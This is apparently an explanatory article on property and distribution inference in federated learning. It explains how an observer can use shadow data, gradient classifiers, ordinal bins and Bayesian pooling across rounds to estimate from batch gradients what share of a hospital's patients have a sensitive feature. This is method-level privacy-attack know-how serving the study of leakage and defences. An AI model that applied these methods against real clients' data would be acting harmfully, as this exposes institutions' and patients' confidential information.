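# Gradient-based property leakage in federated learning: what batch gradients reveal about how common a sensitive feature is

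## Federated learning and the meaning of property leakage

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties who do not want to share it. Each party (a client) keeps its records, uses them to compute how the shared model should change, and sends only that change to a central server. The server combines these changes and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, whose owners' typing and photographs are useful for training but private. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and smart replies on Android, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues recount in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). Hospitals have used it to train on medical records, and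 banks to train fraud detectors.

McMahan and colleagues argue that federated learning helps protect privacy because an update can never contain more information than the records behind it, and will usually contain much less. But an update can still reveal private information. They note in a footnote that if a simple text model has one input per word, the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the phone's owner typed. Property leakage is less obvious. An update also depends on the make-up of the records behind it, so someone who sees the update can estimate how many of those records share some feature, even one that the model neither uses nor predicts.

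In the running example, several hospitals jointly train a model that predicts which patients will die during their stay. Before training, they delete the patient's sex from every record. An observer, meaning anyone who tries to learn about a client's data from what the parties exchange, wants to know what share of each hospital's patients are women.

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) describes a close real counterpart to this example, in which such models were trained across 21 Brazilian hospitals and 17,022 patients. The hospitals with fewer than 500 patients gained most from joining. Sex was one of the 22 predictors. Removing it would still have left information about sex in the data, because the predictors also included haemoglobin, haematocrit and red cell count, whose typical values differ between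 women and men.

### One round of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $w$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on a record. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter, and it gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. Training therefore steps the other way. In practice a client computes the gradient on a small group of records at a time, a batch. The batch gradient is the average over the batch $b$:

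$$g = \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{i \in b} \nabla \ell(w;\, x_i, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ holds the measurements of patient $i$ and $y_i$ records whether the patient died.

In the simpler of the two standard algorithms, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the server sends out the current model $w_t$, each client $k$ returns one gradient $g_k$, and the server takes a single step of size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

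Here $n_k$ is the number of records that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total, so larger hospitals count for more. McMahan and colleagues had each client compute $g_k$ on all its local data. Later writers mostly use the name FedSGD for the version in which a client uses one batch per round. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of privacy attacks, uses it this way. From here on, FedSGD means the one-batch version. The difference matters to an observer because in the original version a single gradient already covers the client's whole dataset.

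FedAvg (federated averaging) saves communication by having clients do more work between messages. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, splits its records into batches of size $B$, and makes a step after each batch,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w;\, b),$$

going through its data $E$ times. It ends with its own version of the model, $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages the versions:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

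The client can send either its new model or the change $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$, since the server knows $w_t$ and can compute one from the other. A client takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps per round, so a hospital with 800 patients, batches of 32 and five passes takes 125 steps. Its update combines 125 gradients, each computed at a slightly different model. Wichmann and colleagues used FedAvg for two of their three kinds of model and found that about five rounds were enough. An observer of that network would therefore have had only about five updates per hospital.

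### Who sees what

| Observer | Under FedSGD | Under FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's batch gradient, in every round | Each client's change in the model, in every round |
| Another client | The shared model before and after each round it joins; by subtraction, the other clients' combined gradient | The same models; by subtraction, the other clients' combined change |
| Eavesdropper, unencrypted link | The gradient and the shared model that pass along that link | The client's new model and the shared model |
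| Eavesdropper, encrypted link | Nothing readable | Nothing readable |

The server has access to more information than any other party in federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that whoever controls the server can inspect every message from every client, and that the basic method does not formally guarantee privacy. Clients can limit this access with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of their updates.

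Melis, Song and colleagues describe in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* how a client can calculate the other clients' combined update. The client saves each version of the shared model, subtracts each version from the next to get everyone's combined update, and then subtracts its own part. With two hospitals, the remainder is exactly the other hospital's update. With 21, it combines the updates of 20 hospitals, so a client that finds signs of a feature in it may be unable to tell which hospital they came from.

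Ordinary encryption of the connection protects the messages from eavesdroppers but not from the server, which has to decrypt them before using them. Even this protection is not always used. Wichmann and colleagues did not explicitly encrypt the parameters, though they wrote that real deployments would probably need secure communication. They also assumed that the hospitals and the server were all honest. A slightly weaker assumption suits the study of leakage, namely that a passive observer, called "honest-but-curious" in the literature, follows the protocol exactly but analyses what it receives.

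People outside the training see at most the finished model. Those with query-only access can send it inputs and read its outputs, and those with full-parameter access can read its weights.

Some systems called federated learning no longer expose gradients. In Google's earlier system, the server could read what phones uploaded, so Google added secure aggregation. Daly and colleagues describe the replacement, which now trains models for the Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only approved programs inside secure hardware can decrypt it, so the operator never sees a client's gradient. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had warned that if the hardware's protection fails in such a design, the attacker gets raw data, whereas the older design would have exposed only updates. Hospitals that send their updates to an ordinary server are still exposed in the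 ways the table lists.

### Property, prevalence and the kinds of inference

A property is any feature that some records have and others lack, such as the patient being a woman, whether or not the model uses it. Prevalence, written $\alpha$, is the share of records with the property in a specified set, such as a batch or a hospital's full dataset. If 40% of a hospital's patients are women, a random batch of 32 contains about 13 on average, but roughly one batch in three will have a share below 31% or above 49%. An observer could therefore estimate the prevalence in one batch perfectly and still be far from the hospital's prevalence. The gap closes as the observer sees more batches, and it closes quickly at a small hospital, such as the smallest in the Brazilian network, which had 86 patients.

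Three tasks should therefore be treated separately: detecting that a batch contains any women, estimating the share of women in the batch, and estimating their share in the hospital's whole dataset. Detecting a property is called property inference, while estimating its prevalence, or distinguishing between two candidate prevalences, is called distribution inference. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) observes that detection can also count as the limiting case of distribution inference in which one of the two candidate prevalences is zero.

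Both differ from the better-known privacy attacks on models, which target individual records. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such attacks by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, sets out standard definitions. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on people with an infectious disease, being in the data reveals the patient's diagnosis. Attribute inference starts from a partly known record, such as a patient's age and blood counts, and fills in a missing entry such as her sex. Reconstruction tries to recover whole records. An observer can learn that 62% of a hospital's patients are women without doing any of these.

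An observer who can't reliably infer a feature of any one person may still be able to estimate how common it is in the group. Suppose an observer can guess each patient's sex with only 60% accuracy, which is close to useless for any one patient. If the share of women is $\alpha$, the expected fraction of "woman" guesses is $0.6\alpha + 0.4(1-\alpha)$, or $0.4 + 0.2\alpha$. Over 10,000 patients the errors largely cancel, and solving for $\alpha$ gives the share of women to within about 2.5 percentage points. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also notes that weak evidence about each person in transformed records can average out into good evidence about the batch.

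The original papers use these terms inconsistently. Salem and colleagues use "property inference" for learning statistical properties of the training distribution, which is distribution inference in the sense above. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) likewise calls the estimation of a proportion "property inference". Melis and colleagues mostly use the phrase for detecting that a batch contains records with the property. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, prefer "distribution inference" and complain that some authors even call it attribute inference. They also distinguish the dataset from the distribution that produced it. In their formalization, the observer proposes two distributions, for instance one with 50% women and one with 80%, and has to tell which one the training data came from. In the paper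 closest to the hospital example, *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) define property inference and "distributional inference" as separate attacks on a batch gradient, and reserve the second term for the ratio $\alpha$. Readers who see a high score for "property inference" should check which task the attack performed, since detection is often much easier than measurement.

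### Why a proportion can be a secret

A percentage identifies no individual, so the harm from leaking it often falls on the organisation that holds the data. Suri and Evans describe a lender whose credit-scoring model reveals the racial make-up of its past borrowers, and a company whose spam filter reveals how much of its internal email is negative in tone, which a trader might profit from knowing just before quarterly results. A fraud detector might reveal a bank's transaction volume. In federated learning between firms, the other clients are often competitors, and they routinely receive the shared model. Hospitals have similar secrets in their case mix. The share of uninsured patients or of patients with HIV is much more sensitive than the share of women, but the same technique applies to all of them. The technique also has legitimate uses, and Salem and colleagues mention that auditors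 could check whether a training set under-represents some group.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that inferring a property of a dataset does not disclose an attribute of any target person, but it makes an exception for federated learning where a client's data concern one or a few people. If the client is a phone and the data are its owner's health readings, a property of the dataset is a property of the owner. Similarly, how often a certain face appears in a household's photographs, and from what date, reveals a lot about the family's relationships.

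A more basic objection is that a model is supposed to reveal statistics of its data. A mortality model that taught its users nothing about patients would be worthless. Melis and colleagues accept this, and Suri and Evans admit that distribution inference is hard to separate from the purpose of statistical learning. But Melis and colleagues reply that a model can also leak information irrelevant to its task. A classifier that learns to tell men from women has to reveal what distinguishes them, but it does not have to reveal whether the people in one participant's photographs wear glasses, which has almost nothing to do with gender. "There is no legitimate reason for a model to leak this information," they write; it is a by-product of how the network learns.

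That answers the objection for the glasses example, but less fully for the hospitals. Sex is related to mortality and to the blood values that predict it, so any good model will encode some information about sex. But the hospitals agreed to share a rule for predicting risk from measurements. In principle, the best rule is the same whether a given hospital treats 30% women or 60%, and the server needs only the combined update to find it. One hospital's proportion of women is therefore not part of what they agreed to share, even though sex is relevant to the task. The objection is stronger against complaints about the finished model, where the leaked information describes the pooled patients of all the hospitals.

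### Shadow data and AUROC

To infer a property's prevalence from a gradient, an observer needs example gradients from data in which the prevalence is known. It can produce them with shadow data, which are records it holds that resemble the client's and are labeled for the property. Because the observer also has the current model, it can compute gradients on these records and learn how they vary with the property. In the hospital example, any set of patient records with the same measurements and a column for sex would work, and another hospital in the group has such a set by definition. Melis and colleagues note that shadow data are easy to find for generic properties and harder to find for specific ones. For example, detecting a certain person in someone's photographs requires other photographs of that person.

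Most of the experiments report success as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many papers shorten to AUC. AUROC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to a random batch without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. AUROC is more informative than raw accuracy when the property is rare. If nine batches in ten contain no one with HIV, an attack that always answers "no" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. However, AUROC measures only ranking. An attack that separates batches with 20% women from batches with 60% might reach an AUROC of 0.95, but that figure doesn't measure how many percentage points off its estimate would be for a batch with 45%.

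## Why a batch gradient depends on how common a feature is

A batch gradient is an average over records, so it depends on the mix of records in the batch, much as the average height in a room depends on how many of the people there are men. Let $g_i = \nabla \ell(w;\, x_i, y_i)$ be the gradient for patient $i$ at the current model, and from here on let $k$ be the number of records in a batch. If a share $\alpha_b$ of the patients in the batch are women, sorting the records by sex gives

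$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in b} g_i = \alpha_b\,\bar g_1 + (1-\alpha_b)\,\bar g_0$$

where $\bar g_1$ is the average gradient of the women in the batch and $\bar g_0$ that of the men. Now let the hospital draw its batches at random from all its patients, of whom a share $\alpha$ are women. Write $\mu_1$ for the mean gradient of women's records and $\mu_0$ for that of men's records, both at the current model. The expected batch gradient is then

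$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \alpha\mu_1 + (1-\alpha)\mu_0 = \mu_0 + \alpha(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the expected gradient moves in a straight line from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$. This holds even though neural networks are highly nonlinear, because the nonlinearity only affects how each $g_i$ is computed, and averaging them is linear. The main exception is a model with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each record's values using the other records in the batch. Each record's gradient then depends on those other records, so the path is only approximately straight.

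For example, suppose one entry of the gradient averages 0.8 for women and 0.3 for men. A hospital with 40% women will produce 0.5 on average, and an observer who knows the two means can calculate the 40% from the 0.5. Both means change when the model changes, but the observer has the current model and can recompute them from shadow data. If the two means are equal, the average gradient contains no information about $\alpha$.

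### The client's groups must resemble the observer's

The calculation uses the observer's values of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, so it is correct only if women at the client's hospital produce the same mean gradient as women in the shadow data, and likewise for men. Statisticians make the same assumption when they estimate how common a label is in unlabelled data, which they call quantification. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) sets up the problem with a labelled and an unlabelled population, where the label may be more common in one than in the other. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) states the assumption that the features have the same distribution within each class in both populations, and only the class proportions differ. For gradients, the features must include the training label as well as the measurements. If women at the client's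 hospital die more often than women in the shadow data with the same blood counts, their mean gradient will differ.

When the assumption fails, the estimate is biased. Suppose the client's patients are older than the observer's, and the age difference adds 0.1 to the gradient entry in the example above for both sexes. The gap between the sexes is 0.5, so the observer will overestimate the share of women by 20 percentage points. Collecting more gradients will not reduce the bias, because each has the same shift.

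How much mismatch an attack can tolerate depends on the task. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, tried to infer speakers' gender from the gradients of a model that recognises emotions in speech. They used three collections of acted speech, each with different actors, and in each experiment trained the attack on two and tested it on the third. From a single gradient, the attack was correct 73% to 97% of the time, depending on the collection and on how they encoded the speech. But each client held recordings of only one person, so the true share of women was always 0% or 100%. An error of 20 points matters little when an attack only has to distinguish between those two values, but it could make a hospital with 40% women look like one with 60%.

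### Why the two means differ

It isn't obvious that women and men should have different mean gradients when the model predicts something else and the hospitals have deleted the column for sex. The reason lies in how training computes gradients. A fully connected layer takes a list of input features $h$, multiplies them by a matrix of weights $W$ and passes the result on. Let $\delta$ be the error signal that comes back to this layer, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output $Wh$. For one record, the gradient of the weights is the product

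$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\, h^{\top}$$

so each entry is one component of the error times one input feature. Melis and colleagues give this as the basic cause of leakage: anyone who sees the gradient sees the features, multiplied by the error. Averaging over the women or over the men gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta h^{\top} \mid \text{sex}] = \mathbb{E}[\delta \mid \text{sex}]\;\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{sex}]^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta, h \mid \text{sex})$$

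The two means can therefore differ because of differences between the sexes in the features, the model's errors, or how the errors and features vary together.

In the first layer of the hospitals' model, $h$ is the list of measurements. Haemoglobin is lower in women on average. Suppose that after rescaling it averages −0.5 for women and +0.5 for men, and that the error signal at some neuron averages 0.2 for both sexes and is independent of haemoglobin. The weight from haemoglobin to that neuron then has a mean gradient of −0.1 for women and +0.1 for men. The model is equally wrong about both sexes, so the difference comes entirely from the input.

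The covariance term can also matter. Feng and colleagues rescaled every speech feature separately for each speaker, so that it averaged zero for both women and men, which removed differences such as the one in average pitch. Their attack still worked, so most of the signal probably came from the errors or from how errors and features varied together.

In deeper layers, $h$ is a set of features that the network has computed for its task, but these can still encode properties the task does not need. Melis and colleagues tested this on a network trained to classify faces as male or female. They plotted each layer's features using t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. In the three lower layers they examined, the faces clustered by whether the dataset labelled the person as Black, a label with almost no correlation with gender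 in these photographs (−0.005). The faces clustered by gender only in the last layer.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same in fully trained models. In a test much like the hospital example, they removed age from the records of 55,000 patients and trained a network to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, a score used to estimate mortality, was above zero. From the output of the last hidden layer, they could then place patients in one of nine age bands with 32.5% accuracy, against 16% for guessing. Age is somewhat related to the Charlson index, so the task needs part of this information. Their face experiments are harder to explain that way. They trained a gender classifier only on white faces, so it can't have learned a contrast between races from its training data. Yet they could use its features to tell four racial groups apart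 with 62% accuracy, against 43% for guessing, as accurately as with a classifier trained on all four groups.

Song and Shmatikov also found that the lower layers of a network trained to recognise gender resemble those of a network trained to recognise race, even very early in training. They conjecture that complex data force a network to learn general-purpose features whatever its task. Their experiments examined the features of single records rather than gradients, but the gradient contains those features through the product $\delta h^{\top}$. A feature that separates the groups will therefore usually separate their mean gradients, unless the average error is zero. The gradients can depend on $\alpha$ from the first round, before the network has learned anything, because even random weights turn different inputs into different features.

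Text models leak more directly because, as McMahan and colleagues noted, the non-zero entries of an update show which words the data contain. In a neural network, these entries are in the first layer, an embedding, which has one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Melis and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores of online reviews of medical practices, then inferred which kind of specialist the reviews were about. The most predictive words for obstetricians were "pregnancy", "delivery" and "women", and those for psychiatrists included "mental" and "depression".

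The embedding layer also shows why detecting a feature and measuring how common it is are different problems. Suppose 3% of a client's reviews contain the word "pregnancy". A batch of 32 reviews includes the word 62% of the time, so its presence is informative. A batch of 512 almost always includes it, so whether the word's gradient row is zero reveals almost nothing about how many reviews concern obstetricians. The size of that row's gradient is still informative, because its expected value changes linearly with the share of such reviews, as it does for every other gradient entry.

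### Which layers leak most, and when

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, ran the attack of Melis and colleagues on one layer at a time. They used three collections of face photographs, batches of 32 and three kinds of network. Two of these had convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by fully connected layers, which combine the patterns into a decision. In both, the attack worked best near where the fully connected layers begin, at the fourth layer of one network and the ninth or tenth of the other. The third network had only fully connected layers, and its first layer leaked most. When the network's task was to spot glasses, the same region leaked most whether the attack looked for age, gender or hair colour.

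In a follow-up, *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) computed each layer's average gradient for records with and without a property, which are the $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ of the formula above. They then measured how far apart the two were, using the angles between the spaces that the two gradient matrices span. This method needs no attack, and it gave broadly the same answer as attacking each layer. Leakage rises through the convolutional layers, peaks at the first or second fully connected layer, and then falls. Fully connected layers are often the largest in a network, but size alone doesn't explain the result, because the first one still leaked most when the attack received an equal number of gradient entries from every layer.

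Their explanation is that a property such as gender is more abstract than the edges and colours found in early layers but more general than the final decision, so the features in between capture it best. This fits image models, but not the speech model of Feng and colleagues, which took precomputed summaries of the sound as input and had only fully connected layers. There, the first layer alone gave 73% to 97% accuracy and the last gave only 55% to 65%. Adding the later layers to the first made almost no difference. A hospital model that uses blood counts and vital signs is built like the speech model, so its first layer is the most likely to leak the property. The output layer differs from the others because its gradient also depends directly on how many records carry each training label.

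Li and colleagues found that an attack on a single round gets weaker as training goes on, which they attribute to gradients shrinking as the model improves. Shrinkage can't be the whole reason, because if every record's gradient shrank by the same factor, the gap between the groups and the variation within them would shrink together. An attack trained on that round's gradients could then adjust to the new scale.

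A better explanation may be that the means converge. If a model predicts exactly the right probability of death for every combination of measurements, for women and men alike, then with the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions its errors cancel on average within each sex, so $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are both zero. The average gradient then doesn't depend on $\alpha$, although its spread may. Individual gradients remain large because individual deaths are still unpredictable. A real model never predicts this well, but as it improves, the gap between the means shrinks relative to the noise. The size of this effect varies in practice. On face photographs, Mo and colleagues found that leakage fell during the first 20 passes through the data and then barely changed up to the hundredth.

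### How much noise there is

The formula gives the expected gradient. Any actual batch gradient differs from it because the batch may contain a higher or lower proportion of women than the hospital as a whole, and because the particular women and men in it will not be average.

Both kinds of variation shrink as batches grow. The variance of a sum of $k$ independent terms is $k$ times the variance of one, and turning the sum into an average divides it by $k^2$, which leaves $1/k$. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) gives the derivation for whole gradient vectors and calls the result well known. For a single direction in the gradient, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two means and $\sigma$ the standard deviation within each group, assumed equal for both. The variance of the batch gradient along that direction is

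$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{k}\,\Delta^2$$

The first term comes from variation among women and among men. The second comes from variation in the batch's share $\alpha_b$, which has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/k$ around the hospital's share.

To turn this into an error in the estimated share, divide by $\Delta^2$ and take the square root. With $d = \Delta/\sigma$, the gap measured in within-group standard deviations, and $m$ rounds of fresh batches, the standard error of the estimate is

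$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\alpha) = \sqrt{\frac{1/d^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)}{km}}$$

Suppose the gap is half a standard deviation ($d = 0.5$) and 30% of the hospital's patients are women. This gap is a weak signal. If the groups were equally large and the gradients in each followed a bell curve, an observer who saw one patient's gradient along this direction could guess the patient's sex with only 60% accuracy. Under the square root, $1/d^2$ is 4 and $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.21. The table gives the resulting errors, as one standard deviation in percentage points.

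| Batch size | Rounds | Records seen | Error for each batch's own share | Error for the hospital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 50 | 51 |
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 18 | 18 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 50 | 7.3 |
| 128 | 50 | 6,400 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 400 | 6,400 | 50 | 2.6 |

An estimate of 30% from one batch of 16 has a margin of 51 points either way, which rules out almost nothing. After 50 rounds with batches of 128, the observer knows the feature's share to within a few points. Under FedSGD, the client does much of the averaging before it sends a gradient, which leaves less for the observer to do.

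Nearly all the error in this example comes from variation within the groups, which contributes 4 of the 4.21, and very little comes from an unlucky mix of patients in the batch. If the groups were five standard deviations apart, $1/d^2$ would be only 0.04, and the estimate for a batch of 16 would be off by about 12.5 points, mostly because the batch was unrepresentative.

An observer can also get a gap of half a standard deviation by combining many gradient entries that each have a smaller gap. Real gradients have tens of thousands of entries or more. A hundred independent entries that each differ by 0.05 standard deviations give a combined gap of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.05 = 0.5$. In practice many entries are correlated, so the gain is usually smaller, and the observer has to learn how to combine them from limited shadow data.

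### When the batches are not fresh

The example assumes that every round uses new patients, but a hospital has a limited number of them. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) notes that when a client with $D$ records draws batches without repeats, the variance of the batch gradient around the full-dataset gradient is proportional to $1/k - 1/D$ instead of $1/k$. Once the observed gradients cover every record, the error from an unrepresentative mix of patients disappears.

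The error from within-group variation remains even when the observer sees all of a hospital's records, because the hospital's own women are a sample too. They may have slightly unusual blood counts, and the observer can't tell this apart from a slightly different share of women. With $d = 0.5$ and all the records seen at one version of the model, the error is 7.1 points for a hospital with 800 patients and 22 points for the smallest hospital in the Brazilian network, which has 86 patients.

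Further passes through the same data can still improve the estimate somewhat. The model has changed in the meantime, so the same patients produce different gradients, and their peculiarities do not always push the estimate in the same direction. The repeated-observation experiments of Li and colleagues rely on this. The client draws one batch and recomputes its gradient in each round, and the attack combines the rounds as if their gradients were independent given the property. The improvement they report from watching several rounds therefore comes from computing gradients on the same records with different versions of the model, whereas an observer of fresh batches would also get new records.

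The part of the gradient that depends on the client's data distribution persists from round to round. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an update as a noisy observation of that distribution, and notes that the direction of a client's updates stays correlated when the client takes part repeatedly. This correlation can be enough to link the client's updates even after the system has removed the client's name, which lets an observer average them.

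### What batch size changes

In the formula for the standard error, $k$ and $m$ appear only as the product $km$, the total number of records seen. Four hundred batches of 16 therefore give the same standard error as 50 batches of 128. For the same total number of records, a client's choice of batch size doesn't affect how precisely its gradients reveal its overall share.

For a single batch, the effect of batch size depends on the question being asked. The table below shows the AUROC that an observer who knows the two means exactly could reach from one gradient. It uses the same gap of half a standard deviation and assumes bell-shaped noise.

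| What the observer has to tell apart | Difference in the mean gradient | AUROC, batch of 16 | AUROC, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman in the batch, or none | $\Delta/k$ | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 20% women, or 40% | $0.2\,\Delta$ | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| All women, or none | $\Delta$ | 0.92 | above 0.99 |

The noise falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in every row. A single woman's effect on the average falls faster, as $1/k$, so she is harder to detect in a larger batch. The difference between two fixed shares stays the same as the batch grows, so it becomes easier to detect. This explains results that otherwise seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that larger batches made their attacks stronger, in experiments where every record in a batch had the property or where the attack estimated a share. Mo and colleagues found that a property becomes hard to extract from a gradient once a client mixes the records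 that have it with 30 to 50 times as many others. Those records are then 2% to 3% of the total, which in the linear formula moves the average by only 2% to 3% of the gap.

Small batches do give the observer a separate reading for each batch and the round in which it arrived, which a single large average can't. If a hospital's intake changes, the sequence of gradients shows roughly when. Melis and colleagues used such a sequence to work out when photographs of a certain person entered a client's training data. With a weak signal, however, the timing is coarse. When the groups are half a standard deviation apart, detecting a rise from 20% to 60% women at two standard errors takes about 210 records on each side of the change. That is 13 batches of 16, and two batches of 128 would also be enough. Smaller batches date a change more finely only when the groups are far enough apart for a few records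 to reveal it.

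## How an observer estimates prevalence from gradients

If an observer knew the mean gradients of women's and men's records exactly, it could calculate a hospital's share of women from the hospital's gradient with simple arithmetic. In practice, it has to use shadow data to learn how thousands of gradient entries vary with the property. The observer usually takes the current shared model, computes gradients on batches of shadow data whose make-up it knows, and trains a classifier to predict a batch's make-up from its gradient. It then applies the classifier to the gradient that the client sent.

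### The batch property classifier

Melis and colleagues built a version that predicts only whether a batch has the property. In each round, the observer saves the shared model and draws two batches from its shadow data, one with the property and one without. It uses the saved model to compute a gradient for each batch, then stores each gradient with its label. After enough rounds, it trains a classifier on the stored gradients. Training took less than a minute on average, without a graphics processor.

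Most gradients are too long to use directly, so the observer shortens them with max pooling, which splits the entries into consecutive groups and keeps only the largest in each. With groups of three, the entries 0.02, −0.31, 0.07, 0.11, 0.05, −0.02 become 0.07 and 0.11. The method is crude because it can discard large negative entries, such as −0.31 here, the entry furthest from zero. Li and colleagues used groups of three for tables of records and groups of ten for speech and images. Groups of ten cut a speech model's gradient from 67,716 entries to about 6,800.

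Max pooling also breaks the straight-line relationship between the expected gradient and the share of women, because the largest of several averages is not an average over records. The classifier therefore has to learn the relationship from examples. Melis and colleagues got the best results from a random forest of 50 decision trees. Each tree compares entries of the gradient with a series of thresholds, and the forest combines the trees' outputs into a score between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier on census records and also found a 50-tree forest best. For text models, Melis and colleagues used logistic regression on the list of words with non-zero gradients.

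Melis and colleagues train a single classifier on the gradients from all rounds, so it has to work even as the group means shift with the model. Li and colleagues train a new classifier for every round they observe. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) do the same in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* to detect particular records and misbehaving clients. A new classifier fits the current model better, but the observer has to compute a full set of shadow gradients for each round.

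### The inference game

Li and colleagues define their attacks through a game between a client and an observer, which fixes what each of them knows:

1. The client starts with a randomly initialised model and a training set, which had 5,000 records in most of the experiments.
2. The client draws a secret value, such as a range for the share of women, and then draws a batch that fits it.
3. The client computes the batch's gradient at the current model and applies a defence to it, if it has one.
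4. The client trains the model on the whole training set for one pass.
5. The client repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. The observer receives the models and gradients from the rounds it can see, and guesses the secret value.

The observer also knows the loss function and the training algorithm, and has shadow data from the same distribution. How well a defence works depends heavily on whether the observer knows the defence too.

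The game simplifies federated learning by training the model separately on all the data and never updating it with the gradient that the observer sees. This isolates what one gradient reveals at a given stage of training, but leaves out the other clients and their effect on the model.

The same game covers several attacks, which differ in what the secret is. In property inference, the secret is a label shared by every record in the batch, so that a batch contains, for example, only women or only men. In distribution inference, the secret is a range of prevalence.

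### From yes-or-no to a share

To estimate prevalence, Li and colleagues divide the possible shares into six bins. One contains only zero, and the other five are each 20 percentage points wide. To make a training example, the observer picks a bin at random, picks a share within it, and fills a batch to match. If the share of women is 30%, a batch of 128 has about 38 women and 90 men.

With a bin for zero, one attack can both detect whether a batch includes any women and estimate their share. But picking bins evenly assumes that one batch in six contains no women, which would be far too many for most hospitals.

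An ordinary six-way classifier would ignore the order of the bins and treat mistaking 10% for 30% as just as bad as mistaking it for 90%. Li and colleagues instead use a method from Frank and Hall (2001), which lets standard classifiers take account of order. The observer trains five yes-or-no classifiers on the same shadow gradients. Classifier $i$ estimates $q_i$, the probability that the batch belongs in a bin above bin $i$. Subtracting neighbouring answers gives the probability of each bin $c$:

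$$P(c = j \mid g) = \begin{cases} 1 - q_1 & j = 1 \\ q_{j-1} - q_j & 1 < j < 6 \\ q_5 & j = 6 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the five classifiers return 0.98, 0.80, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02 for a hospital's gradient.

| Share of women in the batch | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Above 0, up to 20% | 0.98 − 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Above 20%, up to 40% | 0.80 − 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | 0.35 − 0.10 | 0.25 |
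| Above 60%, up to 80% | 0.10 − 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Above 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The attack picks the most probable bin, 20% to 40%. To get a single number, an observer can average the bin midpoints, weighted by each bin's probability, which gives 35% here. Even if the classifier always picked the right bin, the true share could be up to 10 percentage points above or below that bin's midpoint.

Because the observer trains the five classifiers separately, their outputs can be inconsistent. If $q_2$ were 0.40 and $q_3$ were 0.45, the third bin would have a probability of −0.05. *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification* (2019) notes that methods of this kind may need clipping and renormalisation (setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to one). *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game design* (2026), which uses the same subtraction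 with random forests, applies this correction and reports that models that perform well rarely need it.

### Combining several rounds

One could train a classifier on the gradients of all rounds together, but the input would be enormous. Li and colleagues instead classify each round separately and combine the results with Bayes' rule. Let $P(c)$ be the prior, meaning the probability that the observer gives to bin $c$ before seeing any gradient. If the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are independent of one another once the bin is known, then

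$$P(c \mid g_1, \dots, g_m) \propto P(c) \prod_{r=1}^{m} P(g_r \mid c)$$

The classifiers estimate $P(c \mid g_r)$ rather than $P(g_r \mid c)$, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(g_r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid g_r)\,P(g_r)}{P(c)}$$

Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(c \mid g_1, \dots, g_m) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \log P(c \mid g_r) - (m-1)\log P(c) + C$$

where $C$ is the same for every bin. Each round's result already includes the prior, so the sum counts it $m$ times, and the second term removes the extra copies.

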